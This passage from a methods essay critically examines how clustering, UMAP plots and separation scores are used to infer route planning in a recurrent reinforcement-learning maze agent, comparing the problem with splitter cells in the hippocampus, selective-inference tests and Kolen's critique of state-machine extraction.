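Tuzsus and colleagues separated the trials where the network stayed with its option from those where it switched. A model that predicted the choice from the principal components of the hidden activity was right 99.6% of the time when the network stayed and 70.2% when it switched, compared with 25% for random guessing. The 70.2% is good evidence that the activity specifies where the network will switch to, and that switching is not purely random. But the median network switched on only 14.5% of trials, so a single accuracy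 for all trials would have been about 95%, mostly because staying is easy to predict. A maze table has the same weakness if most of its steps come from places where the route is already obvious.

A colour can also fit the behaviour but suggest the wrong explanation. Tsuda, Richmond and Sejnowski (2023), in *Exploring strategy differences between humans and monkeys with recurrent neural networks*, trained LSTM networks on a memory task. In the version they analysed most closely, a 25-unit network receives four cues in a row, drawn from five possible ones, and has to answer "yes" if the last cue is the same as the first. Halfway through training, the networks wrongly answered "yes" more often when the last cue had also appeared second than when it had also appeared third. Monkeys make similar errors, which earlier researchers had attributed to a strategy based on how recently a cue appeared.

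With such a strategy, the first cue shouldn't matter, so each of the four possible wrong first cues should account for about 25% of the errors. The actual shares ranged from 0% to 89%. Tsuda and colleagues found the reason by colouring the same principal components in two ways. Colouring by the correct answer showed a "yes" region surrounded by a "no" region. Colouring by the first and last cue showed that each combination formed its own tight cluster late in training. The networks received the cues as the numbers 1 to 5, and sequences that began with neighbouring numbers lay next to each other. Halfway through training, these clusters still overlapped, so the networks mixed up sequences with similar first cues, and the resulting errors looked like a strategy.

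This explanation also predicted that the apparent recency effect would occur for cues 1 and 5, at the ends of the arrangement, but not for the three in between, and the researchers found this pattern. They then gave the cues codes with no order among them. Averaged over ten networks, the errors were now spread evenly over the first cues, as a recency strategy would predict, but each network still had its own uneven pattern. In the maze, too, the analyst should make a separate table for each agent before averaging.

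The closest parallel to the maze comes from an experiment on mice. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) recorded thousands of cells in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, in each of 11 mice as they learned to tell apart two virtual corridors. The corridors looked the same except for one wall pattern near the start, which indicated whether water would be available at a nearer or a farther spot. After passing the pattern, a mouse had to remember which corridor it was in.

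The researchers reduced the activity to three dimensions with UMAP, using one embedding for all training days. They already knew the corridor and position for every point, so they coloured the points by these rather than clustering them. In the one representative mouse they show, activity on the first day formed clusters for the different visual cues. By the third day the points formed a ring, and the mouse's activity went round it once per run. With more training, part of the ring split into two strands, one for each corridor. The researchers chose the viewing angles that best showed these changes.

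The main evidence comes from a calculation that doesn't use UMAP. Sun and colleagues measured how strongly the activity at each position in one corridor correlated with the activity at each position in the other. Across the 11 mice, the correlation fell in the stretches before the two reward spots, generally first in the stretch before the farther spot. It stayed high in most mice at the beginning and end of the corridor, which makes sense because a mouse that has collected its reward cannot know which corridor comes next. The same pattern in the UMAP picture is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the layout.

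The walls looked the same and the mice didn't choose a corridor, so neither the view at that moment nor a choice of corridor can explain the split. Behaviour might explain some of it, since trained mice licked in different places in the two corridors. Like the red and green groups in the Doom maze, the two strands may reflect a remembered cue and the reward the animal expects.

Sun and colleagues also trained artificial networks to predict what a mouse would see next in the corridors. Several types of network, including LSTMs, made accurate predictions, so they must have encoded which corridor the mouse was in. Yet their activity in places that looked the same remained highly correlated between the corridors. A network's output depends only on certain directions in activation space, and a small difference along those directions is enough to change it. K-means can easily miss such a difference,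 so a maze agent's network may still contain information about the route even if both clusters contain the same mix of routes.

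## Separating the chosen route from what the agent sees and where it is

If the network holds a plan for one of the routes, its activity should reflect that plan while the agent is still in the area both routes share. In the shortcut maze, this area is the space below the corridor. Two of the four trajectory sets cover it, pre-entrance for long-path runs and pre-shortcut for shortcut runs. These labels only describe what the agent did next, so they don't show whether the network's activity at that moment was related to the choice.

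### The separation score

The clusters suggested that activity differs between the pre-entrance and pre-shortcut sets, but cluster plots are hard to compare across agents and stages of training. Liu and Borisyuk therefore defined a score on the original 64-dimensional vectors, so it depends on neither UMAP nor k-means. Each point in the smaller set gets its own partner in the larger set, and the pairing is the one with the smallest total distance. The score is

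$$W=\frac{1}{N\,D}\;\min_{\text{pairings}}\;\sum_{(i,j)}\lVert u_i-v_j\rVert$$

where $u_i$ and $v_j$ are partners from the two sets, $N$ is the number of pairs, and $D$ is the largest distance between any two points in the whole recording. Dividing by $D$ makes networks comparable even if their activity varies over different ranges.

For example, with one unit instead of 64, the sets {0, 1} and {2, 4, 10} give $D=10$. Pairing 0 with 2 and 1 with 4 gives the minimum total distance, $2+3=5$, and a score of $5/(2\times10)=0.25$. The point at 10 has no partner and affects only $D$.

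Liu and Borisyuk call this a Wasserstein distance, but the standard Wasserstein distance leaves no points out. It treats the sets as two piles of sand with the same total weight and measures the average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. Here every point in the second set lies to the right of the first set, so the average distance is the difference between the means, $16/3-1/2\approx4.83$. Divided by $D$, this is 0.48, almost twice the score.

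Leaving points out matters because the sizes of the sets change during training. Suppose the layer has only two states, A and B, which are the largest possible distance apart. Long runs spend half of their 1,000 steps in each state, and shortcut runs spend all their steps in A. If there are 500 shortcut steps, they can all be paired with long-run steps in A, and the score is 0. If there are 1,000, half of them must be paired with long-run steps in B, and the score is 0.5, even though the activity on each route has not changed. As an agent learns to use the shortcut, its pre-shortcut set grows towards the size of its pre-entrance set, and the score can rise for this reason alone. Drawing equal numbers of steps from both sets would prevent this.

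We also shouldn't expect a score of 0 when the routes do not differ. In the earlier example with 64 noisy units, two states from the same route were typically about 1.13 apart, and even the best match among several hundred would be some distance away. To find a realistic floor, the analyst can randomly split the runs on a single route in half and compute the score between the halves.

### The score rises, and so does the difference in what the agent sees

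During training, the score between the pre-entrance and pre-shortcut sets rose more than the score for any other pair and was most closely related to shortcut use. Liu and Borisyuk based their conclusion about the intended route on this result.

However, better agents also see more different things on the two routes. Because the pink wall disappears when the shortcut opens, no shortcut run ever includes it. How many of the long runs include it depends on how well the agent has learned the shortcut. With 50 open and 50 closed episodes, all of them successful, the numbers are:

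| Shortcut use when open | Shortcut runs | Long runs | Long runs with the pink wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 90 | 56% |
| 60% | 30 | 70 | 71% |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 100% |

In the last row, the route and the landmark are the same variable. A network with no memory that only responded to pink would still separate the two sets, and the separation would increase as the agent improved. Liu and Borisyuk raise this problem and offer several replies.

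Agents trained with $p=0.8$ take the shortcut about 90% of the time by 2 million training steps. Their performance then levels off, but their score continues to rise. Liu and Borisyuk reply that what these agents see has stabilised by then, so the later rise must have another cause. But the inputs are only roughly stable. At 90%, five of the 50 open runs still go the long way, and these are the only runs in the pre-entrance set without the pink wall. If the agent later takes the shortcut in those runs too, the network's inputs will no longer overlap between the sets.

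A better reply is to compute the score from open episodes alone. All the walls are then white, so colour can't separate the routes, but Liu and Borisyuk still found that the score increased with shortcut use. The changing set sizes can't explain the whole relation either. Among open episodes, the two sets become more equal in size until shortcut use reaches about 50%, then less equal, which would tend to lower the score.

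What the agent sees can differ even among open episodes, because the gap is visible. A sight line that passes through it returns the distance to a wall farther away. If one agent starts facing the gap and another starts facing a corner, only the first has evidence that the shortcut is open. The activity could then separate runs in which the agent has seen the gap from runs in which it hasn't. There is also little data on the long route in the best agents. At 98% shortcut use, the pre-entrance set comes from a single open run. That run probably began near the permanent entrance, where the long route is little or no longer than the shortcut.

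### Prescribed trajectories

To remove the influence of behaviour altogether, Liu and Borisyuk copied the actions of one agent that took the shortcut about 60% of the time and imposed them on other agents. Because the maze is deterministic, the same starts and actions give every network identical input and fix the number of steps in each set. The 60% rate is convenient because it gives about 30 shortcut runs and 20 long runs among the 50 open episodes.

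The score still rose with training. The inputs were the same at every checkpoint, so the rise must have come from changes in the network's weights. This is good evidence that training makes the recurrent layer distinguish these runs more strongly. But the differences between groups trained with different $p$ shrank or vanished under the two controls, so much of the gap in the original scores probably came from how often each group took the shortcut and what it saw as a result.

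The control also changes what the score means. The recorded agent no longer chooses its route. It is more like a passenger in a car, who may remember which streets the car has passed without having any say in where it goes next. If the recurrent layer starts at zero, its state under prescribed trajectories is

$$h_t=F(o_1,o_2,\dots,o_t)$$

where $F$ stands for the repeated application of the layer's update. The two sets contain different sequences of observations, so a separation between them shows that the network is sensitive to its input history. It does not show that the network holds a plan of its own.

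The same equation applies when the agent follows its own policy, so we can't require a plan to be independent of earlier inputs. The layer is in the same state in any two runs with identical observations so far, even if a random choice of action then sends them down different routes. We can more reasonably require that the activity differs between routes when the agent's present position, heading and view are the same, and that this difference predicts the agent's own choice. To find out whether the difference helps cause the choice, the analyst would still have to change the activity and watch what the agent does.

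Liu and Borisyuk noticed that controlling the inputs with prescribed trajectories can weaken representations, and they warn that some encodings might not appear at all. They therefore recommend analysing networks under their own policies as well. Their concern is reasonable because a network that would always take an open shortcut has little experience of passing one, and its activity during an imposed long run may be unlike its normal activity. A low score under prescribed trajectories is therefore weak evidence against a plan, but this doesn't make a high score evidence for one.

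As a compromise, the analyst could check how probable each imposed action was under the recorded network's own policy, and keep only the runs in which the network would usually have taken the same actions. These runs have identical inputs across agents but stay close to each agent's natural behaviour. There may be few of them if the agents behave very differently.

### Units that respond to the landmark

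Liu and Borisyuk also asked which units produce the separation. For each unit, they made one heatmap from the 50 closed episodes and another from the 50 open ones, and used the absolute difference between them as a landmark sensitivity score. The two heatmaps look clearly different above a score of about 20. Late in training, the landmark-sensitive units separated the routes more than the other units did, even in open episodes, where the pink wall is always absent.

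This fits a simple account in which the network detects the missing wall and the agent then heads for the gap. The activity would then encode the missing wall, which is the reason for the choice, and perhaps nothing more about the route. The paper calls the trajectory encoding independent of cue availability, which seems too strong if the units that respond to the cue contribute most to that encoding.

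But the name "landmark-sensitive" may be misleading. In a well-trained agent, all closed episodes go the long way and nearly all open episodes take the shortcut. A unit whose activity depended on the route and not at all on colour would therefore also have different heatmaps in open and closed episodes, so it would count as landmark-sensitive.

The same problem affects another of their findings. Landmark sensitivity dipped early in training, especially in agents trained with $p$ above 0.1. Later, agents with high $p$ overtook those with low $p$, although they saw the pink wall less often. Agents near 100% shortcut use reached average scores above 20 regardless of $p$. Liu and Borisyuk infer that using a landmark strengthens its representation more than seeing it often does. They may be right, but part of the increase would occur even without a stronger representation, because better agents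 take different routes in open and closed episodes.

Long runs with the shortcut open can help separate the two explanations, because they have the same route as closed runs but the same landmark as shortcut runs. An agent that takes the shortcut half the time provides about 25 of them. If the activity in these runs is closer to that in shortcut runs, it mainly reflects the landmark. If it is closer to that in closed runs, it mainly reflects the route, or the missing wall has not yet affected it.

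*ACC neural ensemble dynamics are structured by strategy prevalence* applies similar reasoning to the anterior cingulate cortex of rats. The rats learned sequences of choices such as left-left-right, and the rewarded sequence changed without warning. In expert rats, the favoured and rewarded sequences were strongly correlated, so the researchers looked at the periods just after a change, when rats often continued with the old sequence. Activity in these periods did not form a separate cluster, and was on average 0.43 away from other activity recorded while the same sequence was dominant. The activity thus seemed to follow what the rats were doing, even after the task had changed.

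### Splitter cells

Neuroscientists have dealt with a very similar problem since 2000. Place cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular location. Some of them, called splitter cells, fire differently on a shared stretch of a maze depending on where the animal came from or where it is going. Two independent studies first reported splitter cells, one using a figure-of-eight T-maze and the other a W-shaped maze (Duvelle, Grieves and van der Meer, 2023, *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal*).

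Wood, Dudchenko and colleagues (2000, *Hippocampal neurons encode information about different types of memory episodes*) recorded hippocampal cells in rats that alternated between left and right turns at the end of a T-maze's central stem. Two-thirds of the cells fired differently on the stem before left and right turns, even after the researchers allowed for differences in how the rats ran. Across the many later studies, the share is typically 10% to 60% of the place cells active on the stretch shared by both routes.

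In continuous alternation, a rat that has just come from the left is about to go right, so the task cannot separate the effects of its past and future routes. Duvelle and colleagues give the example of a plus-shaped maze, where a rat can start in the north or south arm and finish in the east or west. While the rat is still in the south arm, a difference in neural activity between runs that will end in the east and west must be prospective, or about the future. Once it is in the east arm, a difference between runs from the north and south must be retrospective, or about the past. Lesions of the nucleus reuniens, which lies on a pathway from the prefrontal cortex to the hippocampus, affected prospective splitting but not retrospective splitting.

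In the shortcut maze, an agent that starts near the permanent entrance has more reason to go the long way, so a memory of where it started can look like a plan for the route. To separate the memory from the plan, the analyst needs groups of runs that begin in the same region but take different routes.

Duvelle and colleagues also list several things a splitter signal might encode besides the trajectory. One is the goal, but both routes in the shortcut maze lead to the same goal, so it can't explain the separation there. Another is the state of the task, which in the maze would be whether the shortcut is open. The signal could also encode the current policy, such as turning left at the junction. For the maze agent, the list should also include the expected time until the reward, since the recurrent layer also feeds the value estimate.

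They recommend looking at whole populations of cells as well as single cells. Splitting then appears as a distance between two paths through activation space while the animal is in the same place. The separation score is meant to measure essentially this distance, but it does not require the animal or agent to be in the same place.

Later studies show why this requirement matters. Euston and McNaughton (2006), in *Apparent Encoding of Sequential Context in Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, examined sequences such as A-B-C-B-A, in which the same element occurs in two contexts. Variation in the rats' behaviour explained why some neurons seemed to distinguish the contexts. For instance, a rat that has just come from one side may still be running at a slightly different angle, so a cell that responds to the angle will appear to encode the turn.

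This mistake may be even easier to make with populations of neurons than with single cells. *How Much Does Movement and Location Encoding Impact Prefrontal Cortex Activity?* reports that limb movements, poses and locations had little effect on individual neurons in the rat prefrontal cortex but a prominent effect on the combined activity of many neurons. The separation score combines all 64 units, so small effects of heading or position on each unit could add up in the same way.

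*Trajectory-modulated hippocampal neurons persist throughout memory-guided navigation* controls for differences in position and touch by restricting the shared stem to the part where a mouse's left and right paths no longer diverge. Otherwise, the mouse might still be brushing one wall with its whiskers after a turn, and the touch alone could make neural activity differ between routes.

*Early Spatial and Contextual Coding Deficits in Hippocampal CA1 Precede Performance Decline* divides the stem into 1 cm sections and compares left-turn and right-turn trials in each. The researchers shuffled the turn labels among trials 1,000 times to find out how large a difference chance can produce. They also fitted a model with both turn direction and running speed to check that speed did not explain the difference.

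A cell in that study counts as a splitter if its real difference exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled differences in at least one section. If each section has its own threshold and there are five independent sections, a cell that doesn't distinguish the turns has a 23% chance of passing, since $1-0.95^5=0.23$. Neighbouring sections are usually correlated, which lowers this figure. In the maze, the analyst can avoid these extra false positives by comparing the largest difference anywhere on the shared approach with the largest difference in each shuffle.

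### Matching position and heading

Without matching, position alone can produce a substantial separation score. Suppose the activity depends only on the agent's horizontal position, which ranges from 0 to 300, and the two sets have equal numbers of steps. If the average position is 100 before the long way and 170 before the shortcut, the score is at least $70/300=0.23$, even though the network has no information about the route beyond the agent's position.

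To correct for this, the analyst can pair each pre-shortcut step with a pre-entrance step at nearly the same position and heading, for example within one forward move (10 units) and one turn (0.2 radians), and discard steps that have no match. In open episodes, position and heading determine the view, so a close match on both also makes the inputs similar. Small differences can still matter when a sight line just catches or misses the edge of the gap, so the 36 inputs are worth comparing as well.

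The average distance in activation space between matched steps from different routes means little until we compare it with the distance between equally well-matched steps from different runs on the same route. For example, if steps from different routes are 1.5 apart on average and steps from the same route are 1.1 apart, position and heading don't explain the difference of 0.4. If steps from the same route are also 1.5 apart, there is no difference left to explain.

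Matching needs a lot of data. Suppose each route has 25 open runs with 20 steps each below the corridor, spread evenly over positions and headings. A random pair of steps, one from each route, has about a 0.028% chance of matching within these limits, so the 250,000 possible pairs would contain about 70 matches. There should be more in practice, because trained agents converge on similar paths. But the matches may all come from the last few steps before the gap, so the analyst should report where they occur. Running another thousand episodes is easy in a simulation, and the extra data helps matching more than it would help a cluster plot.

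The analyst lets matched steps differ in the agent's past, so any remaining difference in activity has to come from memory. The analyst can narrow down what kind of memory by also matching the start, or the previous five steps. If the difference then disappears, the layer was probably storing a recent view or movement.

### Decoding the route beyond position and heading

Matching discards most of the recording. Decoding can use all of it, by training a model to predict the route from the activity at each step. High accuracy isn't enough, since position may predict the route just as well. The useful comparison is between a model that receives position $x$, heading $\theta$ and observation $o$, and one that receives the same information plus the recurrent activity $h$:

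$$\text{gain}=\text{average of }\log_2\frac{P(r\mid x,\theta,o,h)}{P(r\mid x,\theta,o)}$$

Here $r$ is the route the agent took, and the average covers steps from whole episodes that neither model saw in training. If the first model typically gives the correct route a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.8, the gain is about 0.19 bits.

The model without the activity has to be flexible, or the comparison is unfair. For example, an agent might take the shortcut from a band in the middle of the maze and the long way from either side. A linear model of position cannot represent this band. The recurrent activity probably encodes position in many nonlinear forms, so adding it would improve the prediction considerably even if the activity encoded only position.

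How much else to include is less clear. If the start predicts the route, adding the network's activity will improve the prediction even if the network only remembers the start, so both models should include the starting position and heading. But if the agent always takes its most probable action, a flexible enough baseline could then predict the route perfectly from those inputs, and adding the activity could not improve the prediction, whether or not the network has a plan. This is another reason to sample actions from the policy.

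The value estimate raises a similar difficulty. Including it in the baseline would rule out nearness to the reward as an explanation. But the network computes the estimate from $h$, and an agent may expect an earlier reward because it is heading for the shortcut, so including it could also remove part of the evidence for a real plan. Reporting the gain with and without the value estimate at least shows how much the gain depends on including it.

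### ForageWorld and the present position

Simmons-Edler and colleagues studied a larger version of this problem in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid where an agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Its memory is a gated recurrent unit layer with 512 units. They trained a separate linear decoder for each time offset and predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. Decoding also improved with training.

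In a 2026 account of the work, Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this "a strong indicator of planning". They point out that behaviour alone can hardly show whether an agent moving towards food has planned its route or is deciding at each step where to go. They also have separate evidence that memory affects the agent's choices. When it returned to food patches, it preferred those it had visited recently and those where it had seen more cows, which it eats.

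The decoding result is weaker evidence for planning than it seems, because the chance level came from the average displacement per time step, not from a model given the agent's present position. An agent can move only a limited distance in 50 steps. If its position correlates at 0.8 with its position 50 steps later, the present position alone explains 64% of the variance in the future one. The present position can also help a decoder that predicts displacement, because an agent near the eastern edge will, on average, move west. With the same correlation and a stable spread of positions, the present position explains 10% of the variance in displacement.

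One of their controls supports this concern. During training, the agent also had to estimate its current position relative to the start. When they removed this objective, the decoder predicted both past and future positions no better than chance, although the agent's movement patterns changed little. The decoder may therefore have relied heavily on an accurate record of the agent's position. Alternatively, the agent may still have planned without the objective, but in a form that a linear decoder of map positions could not detect.

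Comparing the decoder with one given the agent's current position, heading and recent movement would help distinguish these explanations. In the shortcut maze, the equivalent mistake would be to treat successful decoding of the route as evidence of a plan without checking how well the agent's position predicts the route.

### Untrained networks on the same inputs

Prescribed trajectories are especially useful for testing untrained networks, because an untrained agent rarely reaches the goal and its own runs provide little to compare. The analyst can instead feed a trained agent's recorded observations into, say, 20 networks with random weights and compute the same matched distances or decoding gains. Any separation these networks show comes from the inputs and the structure of a recurrent layer.

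This baseline may be too easy to beat over long delays. If the update gates of an untrained layer are near 0.5, only about 0.1% of a unit's old value carries over directly after ten steps. Almost any trained memory will last longer, including a memory for something irrelevant to the choice. A more demanding comparison would use agents trained in the same maze with the shortcut permanently closed. These agents learn to navigate and remember but never choose between routes. Because the gap is new to them, the comparison should focus on steps where it is out of view.

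An untrained recurrent layer may hold the history in a form that the agent can't use. Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability*, trained agents in a T-shaped grid maze where cues near the start indicated which way to turn. The agents learned all the tasks when the recurrent layer was trained, but not when it was kept fixed and only the rest of the network was trained. A trained layer may therefore organise the history differently from a random one, even if both separate the routes by similar distances.

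They also used a variant of PCA to search for combinations of units whose activity followed particular task variables. Some combinations distinguished the two navigation strategies, and others distinguished correct runs from incorrect ones before the agent reached the end. Both distinctions disappeared when the researchers removed the cues. The apparent strategy and decision signals therefore depended on information the agent had received at the start and retained.

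In another test, Pedamonti and colleagues lengthened the corridor between the cues and the turn. Agents trained with a 4-step corridor could still handle one of 32 steps. A similar change to the shortcut maze would lengthen the shared path between the last view of the gap and the point where the routes split. If the separation at matched positions fades within a few steps, it is probably a trace of that view. If it lasts until the agent turns, the network has at least kept the information long enough to use it.

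## How the analyst's choices can make clusters look like a strategy

Analysts apply controls for position, heading and input to a separation they have already found, and these controls don't correct for how many plots they looked at before finding it. Analysts also make several decisions between recording the data and publishing a cluster plot. If they make those decisions while looking at the plot, they can unintentionally turn a chance arrangement into an apparent strategy.

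| Choice | How it can favour a route pattern |
|---|---|
| Agent | The agent in the figure may be the one with the cleanest clusters |
| Checkpoint | A separation may appear at one checkpoint and be gone at the next |
| `n_neighbors` | A low value can turn each episode into a strand with a single route |
| Seed | One layout may pull apart two groups that another layout joins |
| $k$ | More clusters mean more chances that one of them matches a route |
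| Labels | Route, start and elapsed time overlap, so one can pass for another |
| Names | "Heading for the shortcut" and "started on the left" may describe the same rows |

A few numerical choices can produce many pictures of the same network. Nine values of $k$ (2 to 10), three values of `n_neighbors` and five seeds give $9\times3\times5=135$ pictures of a single frozen network. Running each combination with and without standardised units doubles this to 270. With 36 checkpoints per agent, as in the shortcut maze, the original 135 combinations give 4,860 pictures of one agent.

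Suppose a picture made from a network with no information about the route has a 5% chance of showing a convincing route. The 135 pictures resemble each other, so they are equivalent to fewer than 135 independent tries. If they are equivalent to ten, the chance of at least one convincing picture is $1-0.95^{10}=0.40$. If they are equivalent to thirty, it is 0.79. An analyst who adjusts the settings until the clusters make sense, and then stops, could easily end up with one of these misleading pictures.

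### Two studies with four clusters

Liu and Borisyuk report that route clusters formed "often", but they give no count and show the clusters for one agent. They also don't explain why they chose $k=4$ or report `n_neighbors`, `min_dist` or the seed, so readers can't tell whether nearby settings would produce the same four groups.

Their wording also varies in strength. They put "planning" in quotation marks in one heading and call the clustering a "preliminary exploration" in the text below it. In the discussion, they write that the same clustering "revealed the existence of a trajectory-based representation", and in the abstract they refer to the planned trajectory without quotation marks.

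In their defence, the conclusion rests on the separation score between the trajectory sets, which the UMAP settings and $k$ cannot affect.

The sets still depend partly on the clustering. Liu and Borisyuk defined them "following the intuition gained" from it, and apparently scored them on the same kind of evaluation episodes. They then focused on the one pair of sets, out of six possible pairs, whose score rose most and best tracked shortcut use, and selecting the best pair in this way tends to exaggerate the relation.

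The choice of labels seems to be a mild problem here. The sets depend on where the agent went, not on its activity, and region and route are obvious ways to divide this maze. Anyone interested in plans would also have picked the pre-entrance and pre-shortcut pair, because it compares the two routes before they split. The relation held for agents trained with different values of $p$, and most of those agents probably didn't influence the choice of sets. Differences in input and position weaken the conclusion more than the choice of labels does.

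The choice of $k$ matters more in *The characteristic patterns of neuronal avalanches in mice under anesthesia*. The researchers imaged voltage across one hemisphere of a mouse's cortex, first under anesthesia and later while the mouse was awake. They trained feed-forward networks, which have no recurrent layer, to tell images of neuronal avalanches (cascades of activity that spread across the cortex) from images of quiet periods. They then clustered the hidden activations. They kept $k=4$ because fewer clusters looked incomplete and more looked redundant, and they described the four clusters as two types of avalanche and two types of quiet period.

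This rule would support almost any value of $k$. If the activations cover a continuous range, adding a fifth cluster will usually split one of the four groups into two similar ones and look redundant, while using only three will usually merge two groups and look incomplete. A researcher who had started from three clusters could have said that two clusters showed only a subset of the groups and that four were redundant.

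The main division isn't surprising either, because training had pushed the networks to separate avalanches from quiet periods. With $k=4$, k-means then has to make two more cuts somewhere, so the "two types of avalanche" may reflect the choice of four clusters more than anything in the cortex.

The researchers tested some of their other choices thoroughly by moving the threshold for an active pixel between 2.6 and 3.7 standard deviations, loosening the definition of an avalanche, and enlarging the cortical regions by five pixels. The same network design came out best every time. A similar check on the clusters would have shown whether the four types depend on such details. All the data came from one mouse, so no reanalysis could show whether other mice have the same types.

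### Double dipping

Double dipping means using the same data to form groups and to test whether the groups differ. Take 100 random draws from one bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and split them at the middle. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8. Within each half the standard deviation is only about 0.6, because each half lacks the other's values. The t value, which divides the difference between the averages by its standard error, is

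$$t=\frac{0.8-(-0.8)}{0.6\sqrt{\tfrac1{50}+\tfrac1{50}}}\approx 13$$

Researchers usually treat a t value above 2 as significant, yet these draws contain no groups. K-means with $k=2$ would make nearly the same split. More data makes the error worse. With 5,000 draws, the t value is about 94.

Fresh data doesn't help if the analyst sorts it with the old boundary. Another 100 draws, divided into those above 0 and those below, again give a t value near 13. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, demonstrated this with simulated data that contained no groups. They clustered one part of each dataset, assigned the remaining points to the clusters of their nearest neighbours, and compared the cluster averages on those remaining points alone. The test still produced far too many false positives.

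In the maze, any test of whether the recurrent activity differs between two clusters is circular, because k-means formed the clusters from that activity. K-means never receives the routes, so the analyst can test whether routes differ between clusters without this problem, unless the analyst used the routes to choose the settings.

In the avalanche study, the researchers traced where the avalanches in each cluster began and ended. Most ran from the visual to the motor cortex, but in one type in the awake mouse, all or most of the avalanches stayed in the motor cortex. Since the hidden activations come from the images, almost any division of them tends to separate avalanches with different spatial patterns. The difference in paths therefore describes the two groups but is weak evidence that avalanches come in two types.

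### Selective inference and its assumptions

Gao and her co-authors proposed a test that allows for the clustering. An ordinary p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, among all datasets without a true difference. Their p-value considers only those datasets in which the algorithm would have returned the same clusters:

$$p=P(\phi\ge d\mid \phi\in S)$$

Here $d$ is the observed distance between the two cluster averages, $\phi$ is that distance in a dataset without a true difference, and $S$ is the set of distances at which the algorithm would return the same clusters. To find $S$, the method moves the two clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their averages and computes when the algorithm would stop returning them.

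The split bell curve shows how much this changes. The halves are 1.6 apart, which is 8 standard errors if we know that the standard deviation is 1, and the ordinary p-value is about $10^{-15}$. But the points are dense in the middle, so the lowest point of the upper half may be only 0.025 above the highest point of the lower half. If we push the halves together by more than that, points cross the boundary and k-means returns different groups. $S$ therefore starts at about 1.575, or 7.875 standard errors, and the p-value is

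$$p\approx\frac{P(|Z|\ge8)}{P(|Z|\ge7.875)}\approx0.37$$

where $Z$ follows a standard bell curve. The apparent difference is no longer significant. If the halves had been the same distance apart but with an empty gap of 0.5 between them, $S$ would have started at 1.1, and the p-value would have been about $3\times10^{-8}$.

*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) adapts the test to k-means. To make the calculation feasible, it considers only datasets in which k-means assigns every point to the same cluster as in the observed data at every iteration, not just the last. With $k=4$ there are six pairs of clusters to compare, and *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) addresses comparisons of multiple pairs.

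Chen and Witten assume that the rows are independent, that each follows a normal distribution, and that every unit varies by the same known amount. The rows of a maze recording are far from independent, because neighbouring steps closely resemble each other. *Post-clustering Inference under Dependence* (González-Delgado, Deronzier and colleagues, 2023) shows that ignoring such dependence can produce too many false positives. It also proves that Chen and Witten's method extends directly to dependent rows only if every pair of rows is equally correlated. A maze recording probably doesn't meet this condition, since steps from different episodes may hardly be related.

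Weak dependence between rows does less harm. González-Delgado and colleagues simulated data with 50 rows and 5 columns, in which neighbouring rows had a correlation of up to 0.5. False positives stayed roughly under control even when they treated the rows as independent. If neighbouring rows in the maze data have a correlation of 0.9, keeping only every seventh row lowers it to 0.48. This may still be unsafe with 64 columns, because in another of their simulations the errors from ignoring dependence grew with the number of columns.

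If the analyst transforms the data to remove the correlations, k-means may return different clusters, and the test would no longer be about the original ones. *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (2025) allows for dependence over time, but it clusters whole series, not single time steps. The closest equivalent in the maze is to cluster episodes. For instance, the analyst could keep one row from each open episode, recorded when the agent first comes within 50 units of the gap. With random starts and a recurrent layer that begins at zero, these rows are independent.

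For their own application, González-Delgado and colleagues chose independent data: 2,000 simulated shapes of a small protein, from a program that generates each shape separately instead of following the protein through time. They clustered the shapes into six groups, a number they picked arbitrarily. Of the 15 pairs of clusters, 12 differed significantly. The other three pairs all came from the same three clusters, which suggested merging those clusters. The test can thus correct a $k$ that is too high, although it has little power after k-means. In their simulations, k-means did worse than most of the alternatives in two of three settings, probably because of the extra conditions on every iteration.

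UMAP is another obstacle. An analyst could treat UMAP and k-means, with a fixed seed, as one clustering algorithm and estimate $S$ by rerunning it on many shifted copies of the data. But UMAP would probably move a few rows to another cluster in almost every rerun, so the test would detect hardly any real differences. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) cites more recent work on testing entire clustering pipelines.

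Even a valid test of this kind provides little evidence about strategies. It tests whether two clusters have the same true average. When an agent's internal state moves smoothly through activation space, the averages of an early and a late stretch differ, so a significant result would be correct. But it wouldn't show that there is a gap between the clusters or that they are related to routes.

### Kolen's objection

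In the early 1990s, researchers clustered the states of recurrent networks to extract finite state machines, which have a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Kolen raised a more basic doubt in *Fool's Gold*, objecting that the extracted machine may depend on how the researcher divides activation space.

In computer science, two conditions of a system are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible series of future inputs. Clustering groups activity vectors because they are close together now, which doesn't guarantee that they will lead to the same outputs later.

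Kolen constructed a network of three recurrent units in which nearby states don't stay close together. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. After 17 steps, some of the points gave output A and others gave output B, and after 50 steps they had spread across the whole region that the network visits. States in the same cluster will therefore eventually behave differently, however finely a researcher divides the space. The state machine extracted from the clusters then seems to move at random, although the network is deterministic.

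His other example, which he had worked out with Pollack, is known as the observers' paradox. A dot turns on a wheel at constant speed, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is on the right or the left. The record is a run of r's, then a run of l's of nearly the same length, and so on. The runs can be any length, depending on the wheel's speed, but the second always nearly matches the first. No finite state machine can check this for runs of unlimited length. It takes a context-free grammar, a more powerful set of rules that can match one count with another. If the observer watches the same wheels but divides the circle into three regions instead of two, three runs have to match, and this takes a context-sensitive grammar, which is more powerful still.

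The paradox depends on combining wheels of different speeds. A single wheel produces at most three different sentences with two regions and seven with three, and a finite state machine can generate any sequence of a few fixed sentences. An analyst who studies one agent at a time therefore avoids the jump in complexity. But the number of clusters still affects how the analyst interprets the activity. If it changes smoothly as an agent approaches the gap, the analyst might label two clusters "far" and "near", or four clusters "searching", "orienting", "committing" and "turning".

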